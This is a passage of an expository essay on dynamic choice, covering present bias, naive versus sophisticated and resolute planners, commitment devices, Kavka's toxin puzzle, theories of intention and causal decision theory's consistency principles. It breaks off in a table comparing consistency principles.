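| Saturday | Value of going now | Value of waiting, as a naive person sees it | Naive choice | Value of waiting, as a sophisticated person sees it | Sophisticated choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 (go on Saturday 4) | Wait | 2.5 (go on Saturday 2) | Go |
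| 2 | 5 | 6.5 (go on Saturday 4) | Wait | 4 (go on Saturday 3) | Would go |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (go on Saturday 4) | Go | 6.5 (go on Saturday 4) | Would go |
| 4 | 13 | None | Would go | None | Would go |

The naive woman waits for the Depp film until the third Saturday, when she gives in and sees the great one. The sophisticated woman knows that she would give in on the third Saturday, so she sees no point in waiting on the second, and therefore none in waiting on the first. She uses her coupon on the mediocre film.

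A resolute person would do well with the coupon, since her best plan on the first Saturday is to wait for the 13. But she would not write the report any earlier. On the first Saturday, her best plan is to write it on the second, because that Saturday's cost of 5 counts as only 2.5 in advance. She would then carry out the plan at the full cost of 5. She would do better only if she had made her plan before the first Saturday, when all four films were still in the future.

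### When does self-prediction do serious harm?

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that even a slight present bias (β close to 1) can cause large losses. Any single bad decision then does little harm, but a naive person can put off an unpleasant task again and again, and the small losses add up. A sophisticated person knows when she will do the task if she doesn't do it now, so she makes only one bad decision to delay. When the rewards are immediate, a sophisticated person's losses can add up instead, because expecting to give in later makes giving in earlier more attractive. A naive person makes only one bad decision in that case, when she finally gives in.

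A sophisticated person can also do unpleasant things too early. Suppose a student who halves the value of anything in the future must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The finished paper will be worth 12, 18 or 18 to him later, and writing it means missing sport on television worth 3, 8 or 13. Saturday is best, with a net value of 10, and he would choose it if he had no present bias. But on Saturday he would value writing at 9 − 8 = 1 and waiting for Sunday at (18 − 13)/2 = 2.5, so he would wait. He foresees this on Friday, so he compares writing immediately, worth 6 − 3 = 3, with writing on Sunday, worth 2.5, and writes on Friday.

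Sophistication does not always hurt when the rewards are immediate. Suppose that a man values later rewards at half, and has one ticket to use in one of three periods, for a reward of 6, 11 or 21. If he is sophisticated, he uses it at once and gets 6. Now suppose he has two tickets and can use only one in each period. If he uses one now, he will use the other in the second period, which he values at 6 + 5.5 = 11.5. If he waits, he will have to use them in the second and third periods, which he values at 5.5 + 10.5 = 16. So he waits and collects 32, while a naive man uses both too early and collects 17. The second ticket lets the sophisticated man control what he does later.

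The effect on saving is just as hard to guess. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who saves more, the naive or the sophisticated agent?*, study people who spread a fixed sum over their lives. A sophisticated person, who understands her present bias, has less reason to save if her later self will spend the money too fast, but she may also worry more about having too little in old age. Groneck and colleagues find that sophisticated people save more than naive ones if their dislike of uneven consumption is above a certain level, and less if it is below that level, whatever the pattern of discounting. This result no longer holds in general once people have risky incomes or limits on borrowing.

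### How bad can it get?

Kleinberg and Oren represent a task as a graph whose points are stages of progress and whose arrows are steps with costs. At each stage, a naive planner looks for the route to the goal with the lowest total cost, counting the next step's cost in full and multiplying the costs of all later steps by β. The planner takes one step and then repeats the calculation.

For example, with β = 1/2, a planner might have to choose among three routes:

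| Costs of the steps | True total | Total as the planner sees it at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 |
| 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 |
| 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 |

The planner chooses the second route. The last two routes share their first step, and after taking it, the planner compares 8 + 4 = 12 with 2 + 8 = 10 and switches to the third. So it ends up on the most expensive route, which it never planned to take.

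Much worse cases are possible. Kleinberg and Oren adapt a story by the economist George Akerlof, who put off posting a parcel day after day for months. Suppose that posting it takes 1 unit of effort today and 1.9 times as much with each day that passes, while waiting takes none. With β = 1/2, posting it tomorrow always looks like slightly less effort than posting it today, because half of 1.9 is 0.95. If the deadline is ten days away, the naive planner will wait until then and need 1.9¹⁰, or about 613, times the effort of posting it immediately.

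Kleinberg and Oren also show that a naive planner's costs can grow this fast only in tasks that contain a large structure like Akerlof's, which they call a fan. In a fan, each stage in a chain has one step to the next stage and another straight to a shared end point. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (Tang, Teng and colleagues, 2014) gives the exact limit. If a task contains no fan with k stages in its chain, even after merging neighbouring stages and ignoring the direction of the steps, a naive planner's cost is at most (1/β)^(k − 2) times the lowest possible cost. For β = 1/2 and k = 6, that is 16 times.

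Sophisticated planners have a much better guarantee. In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) prove that such a planner's total cost is never more than 1/β times the lowest possible, however large the task. With β = 1/2, that is at most double. The proof works backwards from the goal. Suppose that the bound holds at every later stage, and that the lowest-cost route from here has a next step costing c and a remainder costing d. If the agent took that step, its later selves would incur a cost of at most d/β. The agent now multiplies those later costs by β, so this option appears to cost at most c + d. The option it chooses must appear to cost no more than that. Present bias shrinks apparent costs by at most a factor of β, so the true cost of its choice is at most (c + d)/β.

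If the task is to collect rewards instead, the positions are reversed. Naive agents always get at least β times the best possible total, but sophisticated agents may get only a tiny fraction of it. In the four Saturdays example, which is mild, the naive woman gets 8 out of 13 and the sophisticated one gets 3.

Most of these results are about worst cases, and a naive planner sometimes incurs a lower cost than a sophisticated one. But for tasks with costs, the results suggest that overestimating one's present bias is safer than underestimating it. An agent that underestimates its bias can do as badly as a fully naive one. If it overestimates the bias, believing that its β is 1/4 when it is really 1/2, its cost is at most four times the lowest possible.

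Sophisticated agents can also respond strangely to incentives, turning down a job when its reward is raised. Suppose a job has a first step costing 3, after which the agent can either finish immediately for 3 or wait at no cost and finish later for 5. Again β is 1/2, and the agent goes ahead when it is indifferent. For a reward of 9, it takes the job because it knows it would never finish if it delayed the last step, so it will not delay. For a reward of 10, it would finish even after a delay, so it would delay. The costs then count as 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 and the reward as only 5, so the agent turns the job down, though it would accept again at 11.

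### Paying not to go to the gym

Health club contracts can be used to test how well people predict their own behavior, because members often have to choose a contract before they know how often they will go. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, obtained records of the contracts and daily visits of 7,752 members of three clubs in New England. At two of the clubs, a member without a subsidy could pay more than $70 a month and cancel at any time. An annual contract cost ten times the monthly fee. Anyone could instead buy a ten-visit pass for $100.

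Members who chose an unsubsidised monthly contract paid an average of $75 a month over their first six months and went 4.4 times a month. That comes to about $17 a visit, when they could have paid $10. Eighty percent of them would have saved money by paying per visit. Among those who joined early enough to have a long record, the average loss over the whole membership was $614, out of $1,423 spent.

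Monthly members were also slow to cancel. On average, 2.3 full months passed between their last visit and the end of their contract, which cost them $187. After a little over a year, they were 17 percent more likely to be enrolled than people who had started on an annual contract, even though they had paid extra for the freedom to cancel. Annual contracts ended unless the member renewed, while monthly members kept paying until they cancelled.

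These figures do not prove that members were naive. A sophisticated person might choose a monthly contract on purpose, because she is more likely to go if each visit is free once she has paid the fee. But this doesn't explain why people kept paying after they had stopped going. Forgetting to cancel would explain that, but not why they chose the contract. Overconfidence explains both, if people expected to go more often than they did and to cancel promptly if they stopped. DellaVigna and Malmendier find this the simplest explanation, though they acknowledge that pressure from sales staff could account for most of the results.

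They also surveyed 48 people at a shopping mall in California. The gym users expected to go 9.5 times in the following month, while the members in the club records went 4.2 times a month on average. At 9.5 visits, a monthly contract would have been a good deal. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since nobody checked how often the people at the mall went. But a later review by DellaVigna, cited by Kleinberg and colleagues, collects several lines of evidence that most people are partially naive, meaning they know they have a present bias but underestimate it.

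### Binding oneself in advance

An agent that foresees its own change of mind can try to make the change harmless, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. In the project with costs of 1 and 4, the agent could sign an agreement to pay a friend 1 if it quits. At the second step, quitting would then be worth −1 and finishing −0.5, so it would finish. A sophisticated agent can therefore start the project, and as long as the agreement is free, it does as well as a resolute one.

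If the agreement has a price, present bias may keep the agent from buying it. Before starting, the agent values the finished project at 0.5, so it will pay at most that much for the agreement now, even though the project is really worth 2. If it can, the agent should arrange the agreement earlier, when the fee and all the costs of the project are still in the future. It then weights them equally and will accept a fee of up to 2.

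A fully naive agent sees no need to bind itself, but other people's rules can still help it. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student who has three weeks to complete two small projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one, and 9 with both. Completing the course is worth 16, and her β is 1/2. She does nothing in the first week. In the second, doing one project then and one later looks like 4 + 2 = 6, while leaving both to the end looks like 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so she leaves them. In the last week, the projects would take 9 units of effort and the reward counts as only 8, so she drops the course. If the teacher requires one project by the end of the second week, she does both on time. Removing an option has helped her, which could never happen to someone with consistent preferences. Tang and colleagues prove that finding the right options to remove is NP-hard in general, so there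 is probably no efficient method that works for every task.

### The case for resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen thought that a rational agent should not need to bind itself. An agent is dynamically consistent if its later choices match its plan. Lotito explains in *Resolute Choice in interaction* that this can happen in two ways. A sophisticated agent adjusts its plan to fit the choices it expects to make, while a resolute agent adjusts its later choices to fit its plan.

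*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (Thoma, 2017) describes a woman starting her coffee break. She would most like to watch one episode of a television series and would least like to watch two, because then she won't finish her work. After one episode, she will prefer two to one, but she will still prefer one to none. Later, she will return to her original preferences. If she is sophisticated, she predicts that she would watch a second episode after the first, so she watches none, even though she prefers one episode to none at every moment.

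She could pay a colleague £1 to take her tablet away after the first episode, but a resolute woman would stop on her own and keep the £1. McClennen emphasizes such fees in his 1990 book. One chapter, *The feasibility of resolute choice*, describes sophisticated agents who pay an entrepreneur for a service they could have performed themselves. They end up worse off than a resolute agent whatever happens.

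A resolute agent must reject separability, the principle that only what it can still reach matters. Someone who has just watched an episode without having made any plan would watch another. Under separability, the woman with a plan should do the same, since her remaining options are identical. If she is resolute, she treats her situation differently because she has a plan. McClennen thinks a principle is a requirement of rationality only if violating it makes agents less effective at getting what they want. Resolute agents do better by violating separability, so he concludes that it is not such a requirement.

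### Can anyone be resolute?

One objection is that people can make resolutions but cannot carry them out. Even if the woman sets out to be resolute, after the first episode she will do whatever she then prefers, so she will watch two episodes, as a naive agent would. Comparing sophisticated choice with a plan that nobody can follow would then prove nothing.

McClennen replies that resolute choice is plausible when both the earlier and the later self gain from it. In the television example, the earlier self gets the outcome it likes best, and the later self gets one episode instead of none. He treats the plan as a kind of bargain between them. The coupon example also fits. On the third Saturday, the woman would rather see the great film than wait, but waiting for the Depp film is still better for her than having already used her coupon on the mediocre one.

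But this reply doesn't help with a project that the agent is tempted to abandon. At the second step, finishing is worth −0.5 to the later self. Never having started would be worth 0, since the later self would lose nothing and gain nothing. So the later self does not benefit from the bargain. In any project of this kind, if finishing looks worse than quitting, it also looks worse than never having started.

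Even when both selves gain, it isn't clear why the later one should keep its side of the bargain. By the time the woman has to stop watching, she has already seen the first episode, and she won't lose that benefit if she continues. Thoma adds that the woman's standard for judging the plan has changed. After the first episode, her preferences favor watching two episodes, so she can no longer say that a policy of resisting temptation serves them best.

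Thoma suggests giving up the assumption that present preferences are always the right standard. Perhaps the woman's real goals do not change during her break, and her wish for a second episode misrepresents them. If so, stopping is simply the best means to her goals. This fits present bias well, and O'Donoghue and Rabin similarly judge how well people do by a long-run utility that weights every period equally. But some changes of preference are corrections. A man who abandons a novel halfway through may have discovered that he has nothing to say. (Michael Bratman and Richard Holton defend resolutions on other grounds, as commitments that people should not reopen too easily.)

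Whether an agent can choose resolutely is also partly a question of fact, and the answer may differ between agents. An agent that is unsure can estimate the probability r that it will keep a resolution. In the project example, starting with a resolution to finish has a long-run value of 3r − 1, so it is worthwhile if r is more than 1/3. Judged by the agent's present-biased preferences, the value is only 1.5r − 1, so r must be more than 2/3. The risk is much smaller in the coupon example. If the woman resolves to wait for the Depp film but gives in on the second or third Saturday, she will still see a better film than the mediocre one she would have chosen if she had predicted her own weakness.

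## Does having made a plan give a reason to carry it out?

An agent that finishes a project because it once planned to is choosing resolutely, but it is not obvious that the plan gives it any reason to finish. When the time comes, the benefits and drawbacks of finishing are often the same as if the agent had never made a plan. Hinchman (2017) describes the difficulty in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*. By forming an intention, a person seems to make it rational to follow through later, even if she would drop the intention if she reconsidered. Yet what is rational for her later would seem to depend on how things look to her then. If plans do give reasons, an agent that acts on reasons has another ground for expecting to carry out its plans.

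### What plans do

People often settle on a partial plan and fill in the details later, as the philosopher Michael Bratman observes in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*. Suppose a woman decides in March to spend August in Lisbon. She can now stop comparing Lisbon with Oslo, but she has new problems to solve, such as how to get there and where to stay. Her decision also filters her later options, so she won't seriously consider a course in London that runs through August. And she can build further plans on it, such as learning Portuguese, which would be strange if she were still undecided.

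In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) gives plans these roles, which make intending different from wanting. The woman can want to spend all of August in Lisbon and all of it in Oslo while knowing that she can't do both, but she can't sensibly intend both.

Her plan would be much less useful if she reopened the question every morning. Reconsidering also takes effort and risks mistakes. Suppose the agent in the original two-step project has started, so that finishing will bring 7 more than quitting. Thinking the decision through again would take effort worth 0.5. One time in fifty, circumstances have changed so much that quitting is now better by 5, and the agent would notice this if it reconsidered. The average gain from noticing is only 0.1. If the agent is also tired and would mistakenly decide to quit one time in twenty, reconsidering loses another 0.35 on average.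 So unless something draws its attention to a change, the agent does better by 0.75 on average to leave the question closed.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman emphasises that when people don't reconsider a plan, it is often out of habit rather than by decision. He judges the habit by its consequences, and each instance of not reconsidering by whether it comes from a good habit. This resembles what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called rule-worship, which is keeping to a rule even when one can see that breaking it would be better. To avoid this charge, Bratman applies his view only to cases in which the agent does not deliberate about whether to reconsider.

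People do seem to hold on to their plans in this way, according to the evidence reviewed by Holton, Niv and O'Reilly in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (2025). In one experiment, adults and children chose between two goals to pursue later, and learned the drawbacks either before or after choosing. Those who had already chosen tended to keep their goal when they learned the drawbacks. They had not yet put anything into it, so reluctance to waste past effort cannot explain this. In another experiment, people working towards a goal attended less and less to how good the alternatives had become, but they still noticed when their own goal lost value. Such stubbornness usually makes people do worse in laboratory tasks, but in ordinary life it may save thought, protect them from passing temptations and keep them motivated when the benefits are remote.

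A habit of not reconsidering plans gives an agent some reason to rely on itself. If it reconsiders one project in ten and quits half of those, it will finish a given project with probability 0.95. When it makes a plan, it does not have to predict exactly how it would weigh the reasons later, because it usually will not weigh them again. But the habit only gives it a reason not to reconsider. An agent that has already reconsidered, and now thinks it should quit, needs some other reason to finish.

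### Can a decision create a reason?

A decision may itself add a reason to carry it out, but then a careless decision could make the worse option the one a person ought to take. Suppose the slow train is worse than the fast one by 1 unit, and a man carelessly decides to take it. If his decision adds 2 units in its favour, he now ought to take the slow train just because he made a mistake. Bratman called this bootstrapping and thought it unacceptable.

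One reply is that a decision has side effects that give reasons to carry it out. By the time the woman leaves for Lisbon, she has paid for a flat and told her friends, so she has more to lose by changing her mind. Bratman calls this the snowball effect. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, agrees that people manage themselves by such means, but he thinks this is more like tying oneself to a mast than like ordinary decision-making. The side effects give the later self new incentives, whereas someone who carries out a decision normally acts on the decision itself.

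The philosopher Sarah Paul looks for a less obvious harm in abandoning a plan. Suppose two places for lunch are equally good, and a man picks one in the morning but goes to the other at noon. His lunch is no worse, but he has gained evidence that his decisions do not determine what he does, and this may make it harder for him to rely on a decision when it matters. An agent whose p depends on its record therefore has a reason to follow through, though one lunch can't count for much. But this seems to be the wrong kind of reason, as Nefsky and Tenenbaum object in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*. The man chose his lunch because it would taste good, and on Paul's account he should eat it partly so that he can keep relying on his decisions.

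John Broome avoids bootstrapping with a wide-scope requirement, under which rationality requires people to carry out their decisions unless they repudiate them. Just as the poisoner can meet a requirement of this kind by giving up the murder, the man at the station can comply by changing his mind, so his decision gives him no reason to take the slow train. But Broome seems to think that repudiating a decision is never irrational and takes only a moment's thought. Ferrero asks why the decision should have any authority until the person repudiates it. Broome's explanation is that intentions usually persist until they cause the action, but Ferrero thinks this makes a decision too much like a mechanism that sets off a later action.

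### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle that separates the reasons for having an intention from the reasons for acting on it. Somers (2010), in *Kavka's toxin puzzle*, quotes the set-up. A billionaire offers a man a vial of toxin that would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The man will receive a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. He does not have to drink it to get the money, and he may change his mind after he is paid. Kavka rules out hypnosis, and also side bets that would give the man another reason to drink.

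Suppose the man would pay $10,000 to avoid a day of illness.

| Tonight | Tomorrow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to drink | Drinks | $990,000 |
| Intends to drink | Does not drink | $1,000,000 |
| Does not intend to drink | Does not drink | $0 |

The second row is the best, but he cannot adopt it as a plan, since someone who plans not to drink does not intend to drink. That leaves the first row. By tomorrow afternoon, though, he will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make him ill. He can see this tonight, so if he is rational and knows that he is, he expects not to drink, and it is hard to see how he can intend to. Kavka concluded that people cannot always form an intention just because having it would benefit them.

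The puzzle arises even if the billionaire detects intentions imperfectly. Wapner (2024) considers a billionaire who uses a lie detector, and puts the accuracy of present methods at 70 to 80 percent. At 80 percent, a sincere statement that one intends to drink brings an expected $800,000, and a false one brings $200,000. Having the intention therefore raises the expected payment by $600,000, but the person offered the money still has no reason to drink.

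Bratman describes an ordinary case of temptation. A woman knows she will want to drink heavily at a party tonight. This morning she thinks that would be a bad idea and resolves to have one glass. At the party she will think it better to have more, but if she does, she will regret it afterwards. To carry out their plans, she and the man with the toxin would both have to act against what they prefer at the time. Intuitively, she should stop at one glass, while drinking the toxin seems pointless.

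### Three tests for keeping a commitment

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, thinks that agents should judge courses of action as wholes. He adapts a story from David Hume about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better if they harvested together. But the farmer is about to retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he will gain nothing by helping her. She is a good judge of sincerity. If he bases his decisions only on what is still to come, he cannot sincerely assure her that he will help, and they both harvest alone. He could give a sincere assurance and later break it, but he cannot *choose* to do both. The best course he can choose is to give the assurance and keep it, and Gauthier thinks this is his reason to keep it.

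The toxin case has the same structure. The man's best overall course is to intend to drink and then to drink, so he should drink. Gauthier adds that keeping a commitment is rational only if the agent expects their life to go better than it would have gone with no commitment (quoted in Mintoff, 2022, *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*). The man with $990,000 meets this condition, but someone who threatened to ruin a rival at great expense to himself does not once the threat has failed.

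Critics reply that this shows only that it would pay to have the intention. Levy argues in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* that the rationality of an intention does not transfer to the act. Beddor concludes in *The Toxin and the Dogmatist* that it is irrational to intend what one knows it will be irrational to do. A follower of Gauthier can point out that people who reason like this miss out on $990,000. The critics can answer, as with Newcomb's problem, that the billionaire is paying people to be irrational.

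Gauthier's condition handles the party case badly because it doesn't settle which of the woman's evaluations she should use. Without a resolution, she would have drunk heavily, and by her evaluation at the party that would have been better than having one glass. If she judges by that evaluation, the resolution has made things worse and she should drop it. She should keep it if she judges by her evaluation in the morning.

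Bratman assumes that an agent can rationally plan to do something only if doing it will be rationally permissible when the time comes. To explain why resisting temptation is permissible, he proposed a no-regret condition. As lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) state it, the agent will be glad at the end of the plan to have stuck to its resolution, and would regret having abandoned it. The woman at the party meets both parts of the condition. The man would not be glad to have made himself ill for nothing, and he would not regret leaving the vial alone. So he should not drink, which means he cannot rationally intend to, and he does not get the million.

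The no-regret condition also covers the project with costs of 1 and 4 and a reward of 7, which McClennen's bargain between selves could not. The agent is tempted to quit halfway, but when the reward is due, it will be glad if it finished and regret it if it quit.

It is less clear why how someone feels at the end of a plan should determine what they do in the middle. A man who is always pleased to finish things could satisfy the first clause with a foolish plan. Hinchman (2017) says in *What on Earth Was I Thinking* that Bratman first appealed to the practical need for stable intentions, and later to an account of which attitudes represent the agent's own standpoint.

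In a later essay, Bratman applies this account to the party. The woman acts against her present evaluation if she stops at one glass, and breaks the connection between her plan and what she does if she carries on. Either way, she does not seem fully in charge of herself. Bratman proposes that she may care about governing her own life over time, and not only as a means to something else. If she cares about it enough, she will favour keeping her resolution even at the party. Suppose that, apart from this concern, heavy drinking seems better by 3. She will stop if governing herself matters 4 to her, but not if it matters only 2. The reason to keep the plan comes from something she cares about, so an agent with no such concern would not have that reason.

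The same concern would count against changing one's mind for no reason. In Sartre's example, a young man must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Suppose he decides to stay and later switches, although neither option has come to seem better. Bratman thinks he governs himself less well over time than if he had stuck to his choice. Nefsky and Tenenbaum disagree, because the same values support both decisions.

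Richard Holton's *Rational Resolve* (2004) starts from evidence that temptation changes people's beliefs as well as their desires, and not always irrationally. At the party, the woman might come to believe that a few more glasses would do no harm. If she refused them, she would seem to be acting against her own judgement. Holton answers that it can be rational for her not to reconsider what to do or what would be best. In that case she does not hold the new belief, though she would form it if she thought about the matter.

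His rule is less definite about the toxin. If the man somehow resolved tonight to drink, and never reconsidered, he would drink. But the rule makes sense for temptations because it protects a good judgement from a worse one. The man has no such judgement to protect, because even tonight, with a clear head, he can see that drinking will be pointless.

| Test | Drink the toxin? | Stop at one glass? |
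|---|---|---|
| Is life going better than with no commitment? | Yes | Yes by the morning's evaluation, no by the evening's |
| Would one be glad to have kept the plan, and regret dropping it? | No | Yes |
| Is it reasonable not to reopen the question? | Probably not | Yes |

On Holton's account, a resolution is an intention backed by a second intention not to let temptation deflect the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second intention just as easily. In *How Temptation Works*, Schwenkler describes failing to carry out a plan without ever reconsidering it. He decides to finish a section of a paper before he teaches at noon. He goes out for coffee, stares at his bookshelf and reformats his bibliography, telling himself that the break is short or that the task has to be done eventually. When he has to leave, he has added only a paragraph and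 a footnote. He never took back his decision, but it did not settle exactly what he had to be doing at ten o'clock. So even an agent that never reconsiders its plan cannot be sure of carrying it out.

### Who is deciding?

If plans do bind, a person who carries one out may seem to be taking orders from his earlier self. Nefsky and Tenenbaum illustrate this worry with someone who looks at a menu over breakfast and decides to have an avocado burrito for lunch. If he just gets up at noon and buys one, his earlier self appears to have chosen for him. But if he will act only on what he thinks at noon, there was no point in deciding at breakfast.

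The philosopher David Velleman argued that a decision must give the later self a reason, so that it can follow the plan of its own accord. Nefsky and Tenenbaum reply that giving people reasons can be a way of coercing them, as robbers do. Replacing the reason with a rational requirement does not help either, they argue. They imagine someone who scatters dirty laundry around a neighbour's house and blocks the exits. The neighbour is determined to get the house completely clean, so rationality now requires her to either wash the laundry or abandon her plan, but she has still been manipulated.

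Ferrero tries to explain how decisions can bind without force by treating them as a way to divide up the work of deliberating. He borrows the idea of an exclusionary reason from the philosopher Joseph Raz. This is a reason to leave other reasons out of account, instead of a reason that outweighs them. On Ferrero's view, an agent can act directly on its memory of a decision if:

- it was not irrational when it decided;
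- it is in no better position to deliberate now than it was then;
- it decided from the standpoint it has now, meaning in the light of what it now cares about;
- it can expect that it would reach the same conclusion now if it deliberated under equally good conditions.

The decision then stands in for the deliberation behind it and adds no further reason to act. It does not bootstrap, or create its own justification, because an agent that doubts whether the conditions for relying on it hold can set it aside and think again. An agent that could always deliberate perfectly would not need to decide anything in advance. It could still make long plans by expecting to reach the same conclusions when the time came.

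Ferrero's conditions are met in the party case if the temptation only clouds the woman's judgement, but not if it changes what she cares about. Under these conditions, an intention to drink the toxin has no authority, because a clear-headed man deliberating the next afternoon would decide not to drink it.

Nefsky and Tenenbaum object that Ferrero treats following one's own plan too much like taking an expert's advice. By noon, the man is probably in a better position to know what he would enjoy for lunch, and he may know that he often changes his mind about it. He then doesn't meet Ferrero's conditions, but he still seems to act freely if he simply buys the burrito. He could also reconsider on the way without doing anything wrong, since he may have nothing more important to think about.

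Nefsky and Tenenbaum answer that there was never a dilemma, because the person at breakfast and the person at noon are the same. If he forms an intention and it lasts until noon and moves him to act, he acts on his own decision, just as he would if he acted immediately. The intention would be an order only if it came from someone else. This seems right about freedom, and it fits the idea that people may rely on their own agency by default. But it leaves open what he should do if he reconsiders at noon and prefers something else. They also assume that the intention lasts, which an agent starting a long project may doubt. They do not claim to have shown that decisions never give reasons.

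### Assuming one's own plan

van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, develop a logic for an agent that builds new plans on the ones it already has. Their example is a household robot called Bobby. The first version of Bobby abandons each task as soon as someone gives it another. The second puts everything off, and reaches the shop minutes after closing time. The third has to buy ingredients at two o'clock, but it starts a three-hour clean at noon, so nobody gets any dinner.

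A better Bobby would keep two databases. One contains its strong beliefs, which do not depend on its intentions. They cover the present state of the world and which sequences of actions are possible. The other contains its intentions, each of which is a pair (a, t) of an action and a time. Bobby's weak beliefs are whatever follows from its strong beliefs once it adds the assumption that it will do what it intends:

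Weak beliefs = all consequences of [strong beliefs + do(a)ₜ for every intention (a, t)]

Here do(a)ₜ means that the agent does a at time t. Suppose Bobby can afford food or cleaning equipment but not both, and it intends to buy food at time 0.

| Belief | Strong? | Weak? |
|---|---|---|
| Bobby can buy food at time 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Bobby cannot buy both food and equipment | Yes | Yes |
| Bobby will buy food at time 0 | No | Yes |
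| Bobby will have food at time 1 | No | Yes |

Because Bobby weakly believes that it will have food, it can plan to cook at time 1. It cannot also plan to buy equipment then, because its beliefs and intentions must be coherent, which means it must weakly believe it possible to carry out all its intended actions together. The formal system therefore reproduces two of the roles that Bratman gave to plans, since Bobby's intention to buy food lets it plan to cook and also rules out buying equipment.

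The logic treats the conditions for an action differently from its effects. If Bobby intends to buy food, it must weakly believe that it will have the food afterwards. It need not believe that it has enough money, but it must not believe that it lacks the money. It can likewise plan a dinner without being sure that the guests are coming. If it learns that they aren't, it drops the dinner, along with the weak beliefs and further plans that depended on it.

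A new intention may replace old ones, but it cannot change a strong belief. Bobby therefore cannot come to believe that it has money by deciding to go shopping, which would be a sort of bootstrapping about facts. But the coherence condition does allow some odd results. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 2, and the only way to afford both is to rob a bank at time 1. The intentions are coherent, so Bobby may end up weakly believing that it will rob the bank, even if it wants above all to avoid this.

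In the two-step project, an agent that values starting at 5 is relying on a weak belief that it will finish. It has this belief only because it intends to finish, so the belief cannot justify adopting the plan. But once the agent has a plan, it can use the belief to arrange other things. A builder who intends to finish a roof by Friday can book a painter for Saturday, and still tell his insurer that he finishes only seven roofs in ten on time. The logic has no probabilities, so it cannot be used to work out how unreliable he would have to be before he should stop booking the painter.

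## Can an agent with constant preferences abandon its best plan?

Dieters, smokers and people at parties drop their plans because they come to want something else. If an agent's goals never change, its best plan on Monday will usually still look good on Tuesday. But the agent may abandon that plan if someone has predicted its choices, if it learns something on the way, or if it can't count on its other agent-moments to do their part.

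### Betting on a predictor

In his 2021 paper on causal decision theory (CDT), *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz works through a game adapted from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The agent cares only about its total winnings over the whole game.

The game starts with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty. The closed box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected it to take both. The agent may take only the closed box, take both, or toss a fair coin to decide. The predictor always foresees which of these the agent will choose, but not how the coin will land. So if the agent tosses the coin, the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty.

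Then, before anyone opens the closed box, the agent must bet on whether the predictor correctly foresaw how many boxes the agent took. Betting that the predictor was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

| Plan | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
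| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet "right" | $75 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet "wrong" | $125 | $25 |

The figures for the coin are averages over heads and tails.

Schwarz thinks an agent following CDT should choose an option only if it is stable, meaning that it would still look best to an agent sure of choosing it. Suppose the agent can choose a whole plan at the start. If it settles on one box and "right", it can be sure that the closed box is full, and then two boxes and "wrong" would pay $175 instead of $125. If it settles on two boxes and "wrong", it can be sure that the closed box is empty, and then one box and "wrong" would pay $75 instead of losing $25. Only the last plan in the table is stable. An agent that settles on it thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, so it expects $75 on average, and no other plan has a higher expected payoff.

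Now suppose the agent makes the two choices one at a time. If it has taken one box or two without using the coin, it knows that the predictor foresaw this, so it will bet on "right". Knowing that about itself, it can settle on one box and expect $125. This choice is stable because neither alternative is better. Switching to two boxes would leave it with only $25, because it would still bet on "right" and would lose, and switching to the coin would bring $125 on average. Settling on two boxes or on the coin would also be stable, but the agent would then expect only $25 or $75, respectively.

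An agent that takes the best stable option at each step therefore does something quite different from the only plan it could have chosen as a whole, and oddly, it does better. If it could bind itself to a plan at the start, doing so would cost it $50 on average. For any given contents of the box, the coin plan is at least as good as taking one box and betting on "right". But an agent in control of both choices can't settle on taking one box, because it would see a chance to surprise the predictor. The predictor foresees this and does not reliably fill the box.

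Ahmed's original game has no coin, and he used it against CDT. People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem say that one shouldn't choose an act when one knows that another would bring more. Ahmed replies that the same should then hold for a series of acts. Yet the agent that takes one box and bets on "right" knows that two boxes and "wrong" would have brought $50 more. Schwarz answers in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* that the agent never controls both choices at once. At each point, it does as well as it can with the choice it has, and it should treat its later choice as it would treat another person's. This is a fair defence of each step, but it implies that an agent that makes its choices one at a time does not really choose a plan.

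### Four principles of consistency

Schwarz distinguishes two forms of CDT. The permissive form lets an agent choose any stable option, while the best-equilibrium form lets it choose only the best of the stable ones. He then compares four principles that are easy to confuse. He assumes that the agent is rational, has constant basic desires, and receives no relevant information about the world between its choices.

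| Principle | Permissive CDT | Best-equilibrium CDT |
|---|---|---|
| DC1: If an agent may choose a plan as a whole, it may choose each step when it gets there | Holds, apart from some odd cases | Fails |
| DC2: If a plan has the highest expected utility, so does each act in it once the earlier acts are done | Fails | Fails |
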